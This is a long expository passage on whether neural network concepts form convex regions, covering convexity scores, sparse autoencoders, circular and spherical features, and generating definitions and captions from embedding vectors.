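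Some evidence from people supports the idea that concepts are convex regions. Jäger found in 2010 that colour terms in the world's languages name convex regions, with only negligible deviations. Igor Douven had people classify vessels of different shapes as bowls or vases, then drew the smallest convex region around everything a person had called a bowl. With few exceptions, that region contained only vessels the person had called bowls.

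### The case against convexity

Hernández-Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that none of these arguments requires convexity. Prototypes need only a star-shaped region, which has a central point that can be joined to every other point in the region by a straight line that stays inside it. A five-pointed star meets this condition but isn't convex. The savings in memory and learning come from storing prototypes, whatever shape the categories have. Jäger's model assumes straight-line distance from the start, so it can't count as evidence for convexity.

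With other distances, the prototype argument fails. Take two prototypes at (0, 0) and (8, 4) and measure Manhattan distance. The points (5, 0) and (1, 8) both belong to the first prototype, at distances of 5 and 9, compared with 7 and 11 from the second. The point halfway between them, (3, 4), is 7 from the first prototype and only 5 from the second, so it belongs to the second. Manhattan and Euclidean distance are both cases of

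d(a, b) = (Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

with p = 1 for Manhattan and p = 2 for Euclidean. Gärdenfors expects Euclidean distance within a domain, but Hernández-Conde points to a 1972 experiment on integral dimensions in which the best fit was p = 1.7. At that value, the regions are close to convex but can still bend inwards.

Convexity can fail even with Euclidean distance. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but only one fox may hesitate to call a new animal a fox. One way Hernández-Conde models this is to multiply the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples seen. This doubles the distance to the fox prototype and hardly changes the distance to the dog prototype. If the dog prototype is at (0, 0) and the fox prototype is at (3, 0), the fox region is a disc of radius 2 around (4, 0), and the dog region is everything outside it. Animals at (4, 3) and (4, −3) count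 as dogs, but an animal halfway between them counts as a fox, so the dog region is not convex.

The region for *dog* isn't star-shaped around its prototype, because the line from the prototype at (0, 0) to a dog at (7, 0) passes through the region for *fox*. Hernández-Conde leaves it to psychologists to test whether people do weight concepts in this way, but if they do, the weaker criterion of star-shapedness fails too.

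Other objections cite particular concepts as counterexamples. Swans, for example, are white or black but not grey, so their colours form two separate regions. Gärdenfors replied in 2019 that *swan* depends on shape, not colour, and accepted that convexity is an empirical claim that might be false. But without a rule for which domains belong to a concept, one could dismiss any counterexample this way.

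The evidence also comes mostly from single domains, above all colour, whereas concepts such as *dog* and *car* span many. Those concepts are better examples of natural concepts than colours are, since children learn them earlier and they carry more information. "It is snow" tells a listener more than "it is white" because it also conveys temperature and texture. Distance across domains is usually measured as Manhattan distance, so the prototype argument doesn't extend to concepts that span several domains.

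Lucas Bechberger and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger add that convexity can hide correlations. Their example is the concept *child* in a space with one axis for age and one for height. With Manhattan distance, a point is between two others if it lies in the rectangle with those two at opposite corners, so only boxes are convex. A box for ages 0 to 12 and heights from 50 to 155 cm includes a one-year-old who is 150 cm tall.

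They prefer star-shaped regions made of overlapping boxes. For example, one box could cover ages 0 to 6 and heights from 50 to 120 cm, and another ages 4 to 12 and heights from 100 to 155 cm. Their overlap serves as the centre. Neither box includes a one-year-old who is 150 cm tall, but such a person would still be a child. The correlation between age and height makes this combination unlikely without affecting who counts as a child, so one could instead keep the single box and record how probable each part of it is.

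### Two scores for convexity

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept's region as the set of inputs that the model assigns to a class. It measures convexity with two scores for each class at each layer.

For the Euclidean score, the researchers take two inputs from the same class, compute ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations, and run each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of the ten points that the network assigns to the class, averaged over many pairs.

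A region can score high without being convex. One example is the region "very sweet or very sour", with a threshold of 6 for each quality. Of ten points between honey and lemon, four are very sweet, four are very sour and two are neither, so this pair scores 0.8. Pairs of sweet foods score 1, which raises the average.

The graph score allows for curved arrangements. The researchers link each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest path from one member of a class to another along these links. The score is the share of points on the path, excluding its ends, that belong to the class. Direct neighbours score 1, and pairs with no path score 0.

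Suppose two dog photographs aren't neighbours. One route between them goes through a dog, a wolf and another dog, in steps of length 2, 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 9. Another goes through two dogs, in steps of 4, 4 and 3, for a total of 11. The path score is based on the shorter route. Two of its three intermediate photographs are dogs, so the score is 2/3, even though the other route goes only through dogs.

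A region can do well on one score and badly on the other. Two separate clusters on the same side of a flat boundary can have a perfect Euclidean score and a poor graph score, while a crescent can have the reverse.

Tětková and colleagues tested five models, each pretrained on unlabelled data. They first trained only a linear classifier on top of each model, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on labelled examples). The table shows the accuracy at both stages and the graph score when the labels are random.

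| Data | Classes | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Graph score with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% | 0.13% |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 72.2% | 77.0% | 25.05% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 9.15% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 60% | 68.9% | 5.13% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 85.3% | 93.5% | 12.74% |

In every model, the graph scores with the real labels were well above those with random labels. The graph and Euclidean scores generally rose from the early layers to the late ones, and they were usually higher after fine-tuning. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after it. The text model was a partial exception because, before fine-tuning, its graph score hardly changed from layer to layer, although its Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network. Across all classes, the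 two scores had a correlation of 0.57.

### Does convexity predict learning?

If convexity makes concepts easier to learn, classes that are more convex before fine-tuning should have higher recall afterwards (the model should recognise a larger share of their examples). Tětková and colleagues found a correlation between the two of 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, so differences in convexity account for only about 5% of the variance in recall.

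*Nature Communications* published the work in 2025 as *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the researchers' university, Jensen (2025) reports that the more convex a model's regions are, the better it will learn a specialist task. The journal version's supplement shows how much this relationship varies, using the graph score in the last layer before fine-tuning.

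| Data | Share of variation in recall explained |
|---|---|
| All five kinds together | 27% |
| Photographs | 7% |
| Wrist movements | 69% |
| Spoken digits | 1% |
| Newsgroup posts | 12% |
| Blood cells | 18% |

The highest figure, for wrist movements, is based on only four classes. Combining the datasets gives 27%, but some of that may reflect differences between datasets. Their scores aren't directly comparable because they depend on the number of classes and examples. For photographs, which have by far the most classes, convexity poorly predicts how well the model will learn a particular class.

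*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) also found a correlation between convexity in vision transformers and how well the models match human behaviour. That fits Gärdenfors's theory, but a better-trained model might have both more convex regions and more human-like judgements without one causing the other.

### How much convexity comes for free?

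In the last layer, the Euclidean score is 100% by construction. The classifier computes a score for each class k from the activation z,

aₖ(z) = wₖ·z + bₖ,

and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). The denominator is the same for every class and the exponential preserves order, so the class with the highest score wins. Suppose class k wins at two activations x and y. At a point between them, its lead over any rival j is

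aₖ(tx + (1 − t)y) − aⱼ(tx + (1 − t)y) = t[aₖ(x) − aⱼ(x)] + (1 − t)[aₖ(y) − aⱼ(y)].

Both leads on the right-hand side are positive, so their weighted average is too. If class k leads by 2 at x and by 6 at y, it leads by 4 halfway between them. The proof works for any network weights, so it also applies to a network that has learned nothing. It doesn't cover earlier layers, because nonlinear functions lie between them and the classifier. Euclidean scores are therefore informative about the network only in those earlier layers.

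High dimension makes a different test of convexity too easy. In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any d + 1 points into any two groups, provided the points are affinely independent, meaning that they don't all lie in a flat subspace with fewer than d dimensions. To find the boundary, we give each point xᵢ a target yᵢ of 1 or −1 and solve

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ

for w and b. There are d + 1 equations and d + 1 unknowns, and affine independence guarantees a solution for every choice of targets.

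In the plane of sweetness and sourness, a straight line can therefore divide honey, cucumber and lemon in any way. This is no longer true if we add banana, because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three foods and no straight line can separate it from them. In 768 dimensions, the size of most of the vectors that Tětková and colleagues studied, 769 such points can be divided in any way.

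They used 50,000 photographs, so this result alone doesn't explain their scores, but each class had only 50. The smallest convex region around 50 photographs has at most 49 dimensions, so another photograph would fall inside it only by coincidence. Almost any 50 photographs, even 50 picked at random, would therefore count as convex under Douven's test for bowls and vases.

The random-label baseline shows that the graph score avoids this problem. When labels are random, a photograph on the path has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to the right class, so the score is close to 0.1% even if a boundary could easily separate the classes. Real classes score far higher because their members lie near one another.

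But any clustering would score higher than random labels, whether or not the clusters are convex. The graph score may largely measure clustering. In the supplement to the journal version, its correlation with a standard measure of how well separated the groups are was 0.86 across 24 ways of grouping photographs. The baseline also covers only the graph score, so it doesn't show what Euclidean score to expect from meaningless classes in the earlier layers. And because it shuffles the labels and not the network's weights, it can't distinguish what the network learned from similarities already in the data.

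### Archetypes and polytopes

Other researchers start from how a network computes its activations and ask what shapes those activations should form. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures. They propose that each activation is a sum of several mixtures, each made from a few typical examples, or archetypes. For example, the activation for a patch of a photograph might be the sum of an animal mixture that is mostly rabbit, a colour mixture that is mostly brown and a texture mixture that is mostly fluffy.

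The idea comes partly from attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from these positions. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the output lies in the smallest convex region that contains those vectors. The model then adds up the heads' outputs. The Minkowski sum of several regions is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each region, and it is convex if the regions are. For example, adding a point on the line segment between (0, 0) and (4, 0) to a point on the segment between (0, 0) and (0, 2) can give any point in a 4-by-2 rectangle.

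If this is right, a concept is a bounded region near an archetype rather than a direction that extends without limit. Making an activation "more rabbit" would work only up to a point, and pushing further would move it outside the range of activations the model normally produces.

Fel and colleagues arrived at the proposal after training a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. The features' directions were more alike than expected if the model kept its concepts nearly at right angles. Within a single image, the activations formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after they removed position information. These findings fit the proposal, but other smooth arrangements could also produce them. The argument from attention also does not cover the MLPs, which add vectors in amounts that need not sum to 1.

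Even if activations are mixtures of archetypes, the archetypes may be hard to find. The same point can be described as more than one mixture. For example, the centre of a square is an equal mixture of either pair of opposite corners. NMF had the same problem with the four foods, which could be described either as mixtures of honey and lemon or as mixtures of pure sweetness and pure sourness.

In a related proposal, Kiho Park and colleagues suggest that language models represent a category with several alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each alternative. Four alternatives form a tetrahedron. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any four vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron, so the shape alone is weak evidence that the model treats the four alternatives as a category.

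### When the tool can only find convex regions

A sparse autoencoder can also make concepts look more convex than they are. In the standard version, each unit has a flat boundary, so the region where several units are active together is always convex. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a group can approximate a concept as closely as desired if and only if the concept matches some convex set almost everywhere, meaning that any differences have zero probability. No group of these units, however large, can closely match "very sweet or very sour" if there is some chance of foods that lie between the two but are neither.

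For a smooth, rounded convex region in r dimensions, m units can reduce the error at a rate of m^(−2/(r − 1)). In three dimensions, doubling the number of units halves this bound on the error, but in 21 dimensions, halving it takes 1,024 times as many units.

In an experiment with two-dimensional clusters, one unit could perfectly pick out a cluster at the edge. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single unit had an F1 score of 0.41, while a group of seven units had 0.89. Each extra unit added a boundary that excluded more of the neighbouring clusters. On photographs of tench, a kind of fish, combining five units raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77.

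The regions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model often don't match human concepts. Zhang and colleagues looked for units that represent the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. Among the units active on at least 70% of the tokens that begin with a given letter, they chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen units closely matched their letter. The unit for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox". The theorem shows which regions a sparse autoencoder can describe, but the network can build non-convex regions by combining several layers.

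Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied concept regions without assuming that they are convex. They collected activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 for prompts about different objects. They treated a concept's region as everything within a certain distance of its activations, which allows any shape, and estimated how much of it overlaps with the regions of related concepts.

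| Concept | Some related concepts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | palace, fortress | 0.27 |
| Cat | lynx, kitten | 0.77 |
| Horse | mare, donkey | 0.81 |
| Bear | panda, grizzly | 0.82 |
| Dog | labrador, puppy | 0.89 |

Nearest-prototype regions would not overlap. Much of the overlap in the study is expected, though, because some concepts include others, as *dog* includes *labrador*. For *horse*, the concept *mare* alone produced an overlap of 0.78. The overlap also changes as the image is generated. For *castle*, it was 0.77 at step 10 of 50 but 0.27 halfway through. The study shows that a network's concepts need not divide its space into separate cells, but it doesn't test whether the regions are convex.

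### Circles and spheres

Some features have a shape that makes straight lines misleading. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) describes earlier work by Josh Engels and colleagues, which found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The models rotate this circle to work out, for example, which day is five days after Friday.

When the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, any set of days passes the test that Douven used. For example, the smallest convex region around Monday, Wednesday and Friday is a triangle, and no other day lies inside it. The graph score is stricter. If we link each day only to the days before and after it, the shortest path from Monday to Wednesday goes through Tuesday, the one from Wednesday to Friday goes through Thursday, and the one from Friday to Monday goes through the weekend, so all three pairs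 score 0.

Even the working week isn't quite convex on the circle. Nine of its ten pairs of days score 1, but Friday and Monday score 0 because the shortest path between them runs through Saturday and Sunday, so the average is 0.9. The working week is still star-shaped, because the shortest path from Wednesday to any other working day stays within it.

Circular representations are evidence against treating every concept as a region of activation space that contains the straight line between any two of its points. They don't refute Gärdenfors, because his definition of convexity uses a more general sense of "between" that can also apply to the circle of hues.

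Berdnikov and Liokumovich found a sphere in the activations of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts about what lies near an object in the night sky, such as "stargazers spot X right beside". The 188 objects included bright stars, galaxies and all 88 official constellations. At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the main components of the activations to positions on a sphere, then tested it on an object they had left out.

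In six of the seven models, the map explained up to 65–85% of the variation in position at the best layers, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A flat star chart would need a coordinate that jumps where the chart's left and right edges meet, and the researchers found no sign of one. Since a linear map can read off the position, three directions are enough to locate an object. The values that occur together form a curved set, so the straight line between two stars leaves the set and passes through the inside of the sphere, where there are no positions on the sky.

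The sphere was prominent only when the prompts concerned nearby objects. With prompts about an object's age or brightness, for example, it almost disappeared from the eight main components. It's also unclear what the models use the sphere for, because they can give the positions much more precisely than it shows. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, had a much weaker sphere but placed over 70% of the objects within one degree when asked for their coordinates.

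Some concepts would not be convex even on a more accurate sphere. The constellation Serpens, for example, has two separate parts with Ophiuchus between them. The maps recovered so far are too coarse to show whether a model represents this gap, because a typical constellation has a radius of just 10 to 15 degrees.

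## How are vectors linked to dictionary definitions and captions?

Researchers can link a whole vector to a definition or a caption instead of looking for meaningful axes, directions or regions. But the text may include information that the vector lacks and omit much of what the vector contains.

### From a definition to a vector

In *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary*, Hill, Cho and colleagues (2015) trained networks to read a definition, such as "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa", and output the vector of the word it defines, in this case *giraffe*. Word2vec had learned the 500-entry target vectors from about 8 billion words of ordinary text. The training data were about 900,000 definitions of 100,000 words, from five dictionaries and the opening paragraphs of Simple Wikipedia articles.

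The researchers compared two kinds of network. A recurrent network reads the words in order and updates an internal state after each one. A bag-of-words model multiplies each word's vector by a matrix and adds up the results, so word order doesn't affect its output.

Let M(s) be the network's output for definition s, and v the vector of the right word. One version of the training minimised 1 − cos(M(s), v). Another used a ranking loss,

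max(0, m − cos(M(s), v) + cos(M(s), u)),

where u is the vector of a random other word and the margin m is 0.1. If the output has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with *giraffe* and 0.55 with *teapot*, the loss is 0.05. If the similarity with *teapot* falls to 0.40, the loss is zero, because the right word now leads by more than the margin.

The trained network works as a reverse dictionary. A user types a description, and the network returns the words whose vectors are closest to its output. Hill and colleagues tested it on definitions of 500 words that they had left out of training, and on native speakers' descriptions of 200 common words, such as "when you like one thing more than another thing" for *prefer*. OneLook, a commercial reverse dictionary, searches 1,061 dictionaries.

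| Method | New definitions: median rank of the right word | In the top 100 | Descriptions: median rank of the right word | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up the word2vec vectors | 923 | 16% | 339 | 30% |
| OneLook | not tested | not tested | 18.5 | 58% |
| Recurrent network | 19 | 69% | 26 | 66% |
| Bag of words | 14 | 71% | 28 | 66% |

For "a native of a cold country", the recurrent network's top answers included *eskimo* and *scandinavian*, although the training definitions of these words don't mention cold. The network must have learned the connection with cold from other words.

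The bag-of-words model ignores word order but did as well as the recurrent network. Much of the link therefore consists of associations between single words, and a good result doesn't show that a system has understood the definition as a sentence. Large language models, however, use word order. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* gave Llama 3 70B a few example pairs of descriptions and words, then asked it to name the concept in a new description. Scrambling the description made its answers worse.

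Hill and colleagues also tested their networks on crossword clues, keeping only candidate answers of the right length. On 150 clues of at least four words, such as "Swiss mountain peak famed for its north face" (*Eiger*), the best network typically ranked the answer third, placed it in the top ten over 60% of the time, and clearly beat two dedicated crossword solvers. Its lead was smaller on shorter clues because answering them often means finding a synonym, which plain word vectors already do well.

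These results show that a definition is enough to find roughly the right neighbourhood in the space. But a network can rank *giraffe* first while getting many of the 500 numbers in the word's vector wrong, so the results don't show how much else the vector contains.

### From a vector to a definition

Noraset, Liang and colleagues (2016), in *Definition Modeling*, went in the other direction. They wanted to find out what a word vector contains by training a network to turn it into a definition. If v is the vector and w₁, w₂, … are the words of the definition, the network computes

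P(definition | v) = P(w₁ | v) × P(w₂ | w₁, v) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, v) × …

Some words in a definition depend on v much more than others. In "having the character of a woman", only *woman* is specific to *feminine*. The researchers therefore added a gate, a set of learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much of v enters at each step. After training, the gate let in more of v before content words than before words like *of*. Their better models also received the spelling of the word being defined.

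As a control, they trained one of these models again with a random vector for each word.

| Word | Definition from random vectors | Definition from word2vec vectors |
|---|---|---|
| creek | to make a loud noise | a narrow stream of water |
| feminine | to make a mess of | having the qualities of a woman |
| mathematical | of or pertaining to the middle | of or relating to the science of mathematics |

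The definitions in the middle column are as fluent as those on the right, so fluency comes from the generator and is not evidence about the vector, but accuracy does depend on the vector. Perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the true definitions a higher probability, was 48.6 with the real vectors and 100.4 with the random ones.

Even with the real vectors, 140 of 200 definitions contained at least one error. The network defined *captain* as a person who is a member of a ship, and *inward* as "not directed to the center". Noraset and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the vectors. *Captain* often occurs near *ship*, but writers seldom state that a captain is in charge, and words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts.

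Automatic scores can miss errors that reverse a word's meaning. The usual score, BLEU, counts short word sequences shared by a generated text and a reference. If a dictionary defines *inward* as "directed to the center", the network's definition contains that whole phrase but means the opposite. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model that also used the word's spelling scored 35.8, while copying the dictionary definition of the word with the nearest vector scored 34.5. The definition copied for *feminine* was about males. Six people ranked definitions of 50 words and preferred the generated definitions to the copied ones by a wider margin. The average ranks were 2.41 for generated definitions, 2.75 for copied ones and 1.64 for the dictionary's own, with lower ranks being better.

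### One vector, several senses

A network that receives only a word's vector can give just one definition of *check*, whether the sentence is about banking or chess. *Improving Interpretability of Word Embeddings by Generating Definition and Usage* (2019) found that Noraset and colleagues' model did much worse on words with more than eight senses. *Conditional Generators of Words Definitions* (2018) had already improved scores by adding information about the word's sense. *Mark my Word* (2019) proposed giving the network a whole sentence with the word highlighted, and most later systems do this.

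The change improved the definitions but weakened their link to the vector. *SemBench* (2026) recounts that definitions were originally generated to make word embeddings interpretable. A system that reads the sentence can take the word's meaning from it or from its own training, so it no longer has to get the meaning from the embedding being explained.

Segonne and Mickus (2023), in *Definition Modeling*, trained BART, a pretrained language model, to define a highlighted word, and examined what it relies on to do so. They rated 800 of its definitions on five-point scales, and the averages were 4.37 for fluency but 2.69 for factual accuracy. More than a third of the definitions followed a pattern based on the word's form, such as "resembling or characteristic of clacking" for *clacky*. When the researchers trained a model on sentences with the highlighted word removed, BLEU scores fell from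 9.1 to 5.7 for common words and from 10.9 to 4.9 for words absent from a sample of 5 million documents.

Sometimes the system guessed a definition from the example sentence. In martial arts, a *suki* is an opening in an opponent's defence. The example sentence described a suki to the chest that leaves a sword stuck between bone and cartilage, and the system defined the word as a blow made by a sword to the chest. A reader who doesn't know the word has no reason to doubt this definition. BLEU correlated at only 0.28 with the accuracy ratings, and the best of the seven automatic measures reached 0.37.

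### The CODWOE shared task

*Semeval-2022 Task 1* (Mickus, van Deemter and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition called CODWOE (Comparing Dictionaries and Word Embeddings). Teams had to turn vectors into definitions, or definitions into vectors, in up to five languages. They could not use pretrained models or other outside data, so their systems could not fill gaps in a vector with knowledge from elsewhere.

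The organisers supplied three kinds of vector, each with 256 entries. Word2vec vectors represent a word across all its uses, while vectors from ELECTRA, a small language model, represent the word as it is used in one sentence. The third kind came from a network trained only to reproduce a word's spelling. These vectors served as a control because spelling carries little information about meaning.

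Systems that turned vectors into definitions performed poorly. In English, the organisers' baseline had a BLEU score of 3.0 with word2vec, 3.1 with ELECTRA and 2.6 with spelling vectors, and the best team reached only 3.3. One team found that nonsense such as ", or ." could get one of the highest BLEU scores in some languages. Another checked 200 of its definitions by hand and judged 52% irrelevant and 23.5% too vague. The gap between word2vec and spelling vectors was clearer on a measure that compares embeddings of the words instead of the words themselves (0.084 against 0.047 in English), but the organisers saw no clear divide overall.

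The difference between types of vector was clearer in the other direction, when systems predicted a vector from a definition. The organisers measured the share of other test vectors that were closer to a system's output than the correct vector was. Guessing would give 50%. In English, the best result was 23% for word2vec vectors, 42% for spelling vectors and 43% for ELECTRA vectors. A definition therefore predicts something about a word2vec vector that it can't predict about a spelling vector, but far too little to reconstruct the word2vec vector.

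The low scores don't prove that the vectors lack the information, because each language had only about 44,000 training examples, some of the dictionary data were poor, and the vectors came from fairly small collections of text. Mickus and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether embeddings and dictionaries contain the same information.

### Definitions as labels for word senses

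Later researchers have mostly used generated definitions as readable labels. Giulianelli, Luden and colleagues (2023) did this for 46 English words in *Interpretable Word Sense Representations via Definition Generation*. Annotators had already sorted uses of each word, from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010, into clusters by meaning. A fine-tuned language model, Flan-T5, wrote a definition for each use. The researchers turned the definitions into vectors, averaged the vectors in each cluster, and labelled the cluster with the definition whose vector was closest to the average. For *word*, the labels included "a single spoken or written utterance" and "a promise, vow or statement".

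Five people judged the labels for 136 clusters and found 80% of the labels good enough. When the researchers instead labelled each cluster with the definition of its most typical use, 68% of the labels were good enough. The definitions also captured differences in meaning better than vectors of the word in its sentence did. Both correlations with people's judgements of how close two uses were are low, at 0.26 for similarity between definitions and 0.14 for the vectors.

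The labels can show how a word's meaning changes over time. *Record* had one sense in the earlier period, a document about past events, and later gained two more, sound recordings and the best score in a game. But a label can also hide a mixed cluster. One cluster for *ball* was labelled "a round solid projectile, such as is used in shooting", although it combined bullets with golf balls and ball-point pens.

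Fedorova, Kutuzov and Scherrer (2024), in *Definition generation for lexical semantic change detection*, treated the definitions themselves, rather than clusters, as senses. They measured a word's change by comparing how often each definition occurred in two periods. Their method matched or beat earlier unsupervised methods based on senses, and a user can look up which definitions caused a high score.

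Generated definitions are still often inaccurate. In *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models*, Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models to define new senses of Finnish, Russian and German words. The models scored higher than earlier entries based on GPT-3.5, but in small samples checked by hand, 38% to 50% of the Russian definitions and more than half of the German ones were wrong, too broad or too narrow. In *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation* (2026), an expert checked definitions of terms from EU documents on sustainable finance. Excluding pairs that showed no change or couldn't be compared, 21% were hallucinations. One fine-tuned model produced 130 senses for "quality management", mostly in response to small differences in wording.

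One remedy is to tie the definitions to a fixed list of senses. In *Inspicio* (2026), a language model defines a verb in its sentence, and the system then looks for the closest sense in WordNet. The model is instructed to leave the meaning of neighbouring words out of the definition, so *shed* in "He shed a few tears" should be defined as "let fall", not "cry". *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) found that another instruction, to use simple language, makes models less likely to acknowledge a word's different senses.

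A linguist who wants to know how a word's meaning changed needs only a good definition of its uses. In this case, the definition replaces the vector rather than explaining it. Explaining a model's own vectors requires a generator that takes them as input, as the verbalisers for language models' activations do.

### Matching sentences to parts of a picture

A caption generator resembles Noraset and colleagues' network, with an image vector in place of the word vector. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei also linked parts of a picture to parts of a sentence. Their system takes 19 regions that an object detector has picked out, plus the whole picture, and computes a vector for each. A recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions computes a vector for each word in its context. If vᵢ is the vector of region i in picture k, and sₜ is the vector of word t in sentence l, the score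 of the picture and the sentence is

Sₖₗ = Σₜ maxᵢ (vᵢ · sₜ).

Each word is matched to the region that fits it best, and the score is the sum of these fits. The table shows made-up dot products for a picture of a dog with a ball.

| Region | "dog" | "chases" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ball | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Best fit | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The score is 4.5. The training data show which sentence belongs to which picture, but not which word belongs to which region. Karpathy and Fei-Fei therefore used a ranking loss on whole pictures and sentences:

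Σₖ [Σₗ max(0, Sₖₗ − Sₖₖ + 1) + Σₗ max(0, Sₗₖ − Sₖₖ + 1)],

where l runs over the other pairs. The first inner sum compares a picture with the wrong sentences, and the second compares a sentence with the wrong pictures. If a sentence about a cat on a sofa scores 3.9 with the dog picture, it adds 3.9 − 4.5 + 1 = 0.4 to the loss. Below 3.5 it would add nothing. The easiest way to raise the right scores across many pictures is to match *dog* with regions that show dogs, so the links between words and regions emerge without labels. A further step encouraged neighbouring words to share a region, which gave phrases instead of single words. The researchers then used the matched regions and phrases to train a generator that describes parts of a picture.

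The links show which region best fits a word. The formula assigns a region to every word, even one that corresponds to nothing in particular in the picture, so *chases* is linked to the dog.

### CLIP's shared space

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, drops the regions and computes one vector for the whole image and one for the whole text. It learned from 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. In each step, training takes a batch of N pairs and scales every vector to length 1. For image vector xᵢ and the text vectors t₁ to t_N, the loss has the same form as the first of ProtoSim's two losses:

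−ln [exp(xᵢ·tᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·tⱼ / T)],

where T is a learned constant. A matching loss compares each text with all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Suppose T is 0.1 and an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own text and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others. The right text then gets a probability of 67%, and the loss is 0.41.

The resulting space lets one compare any image with any text. To classify a photo, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the photo's.

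However, the loss depends only on differences between similarities. If all three similarities in the example dropped by 0.2, the loss would still be 0.41. Training therefore doesn't force an image to lie close to its text, as long as other texts are farther away. In 2022 Weixin Liang and colleagues showed that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate parts of the space, and called this the modality gap.

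### An image vector as a sum of words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) uses the shared space to rewrite an image vector as a short weighted list of words. Let x be the image vector and let D be a table whose columns are CLIP's vectors for a fixed vocabulary. The method looks for weights c that minimise

‖x − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁, with no negative entry in c.

This is the same objective used for the sparse word vectors from 2015, but here each direction is the vector of a known word, so nobody has to guess its label from examples.

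Suppose the vocabulary is *dog*, *beach*, *ball* and *indoors*, with vectors at right angles to one another, and a photo has the coordinates (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3) along them. With λ = 0.4, the best solution subtracts 0.2 from each coordinate and replaces any negative result with zero, so the photo becomes 0.6 *dog* + 0.3 *beach*. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives a version of the formula that allows negative weights, in which the photo would also contain −0.1 *indoors*.

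The modality gap can distort such a reading. In the next example, the first two coordinates stand for content, the third is an offset that all texts share, and the fourth is an offset that all images share.

| Vector | Dog | Ball | Text offset | Image offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word *dog* | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The word *ball* | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A photo of a dog with a small ball | 0.576 | 0.168 | 0 | 0.8 |

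The two words have a similarity of 0.64 with each other, but *dog* has a similarity of only 0.35 with the photo. Even with λ = 0, the best non-negative weights are 0.35 for *dog* and 0 for *ball*. *Ball* gets no weight because every word vector contains some of the text offset, which the photo's vector lacks, and adding more of it would outweigh the small improvement in content. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from the image and the average text vector from the words, then scales the results to length 1. If the averages are just the two offsets, the weights become 0.96 for *dog* and 0.28 for *ball*. The correction removes only what all images or all texts have in common, so other differences between the two kinds of vector can still distort the weights.

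Unlike a generated caption, this list can't contain a plausible detail that a language model added to improve the sentence. But it can use only words in the vocabulary, and they never account for the whole vector. In the first example, 0.6 *dog* + 0.3 *beach* leaves 18% of the vector's squared length unexplained.

An accurate list of words, like the sweetness probe, doesn't show what a classifier uses. The caption "a dog on a beach" would be just as correct if the classifier ignored the dog. Suppose a linear classifier takes the first photo's vector and adds 1 to its score for each unit of *dog* and 5 for each unit of *beach*. *Dog* then contributes 0.6 and *beach* contributes 1.5, so *beach* adds more to the score even though *dog* has twice the weight in the reading. To find this out, an analyst has to multiply each word's weight in the reading by the classifier's weight for that word,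 and check how much of the score comes from the unexplained remainder.

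## Can text describe the contents of a model's activations?

A definition generator that reads a whole sentence can write a good definition without using the word's vector. Similarly, a fluent description of a language model's activations may depend little on the activations themselves. Some methods label one feature at a time, while others insert a whole activation into another language model, which describes it in free text.

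### Labels for single features

A sparse autoencoder returns thousands of unlabelled features. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of single neurons, and the same procedure works for features. They collected the texts that activated a neuron most strongly and had a language model write a label from them. A model given only the label then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of new text. They scored the label by how closely these predictions followed the real activations.

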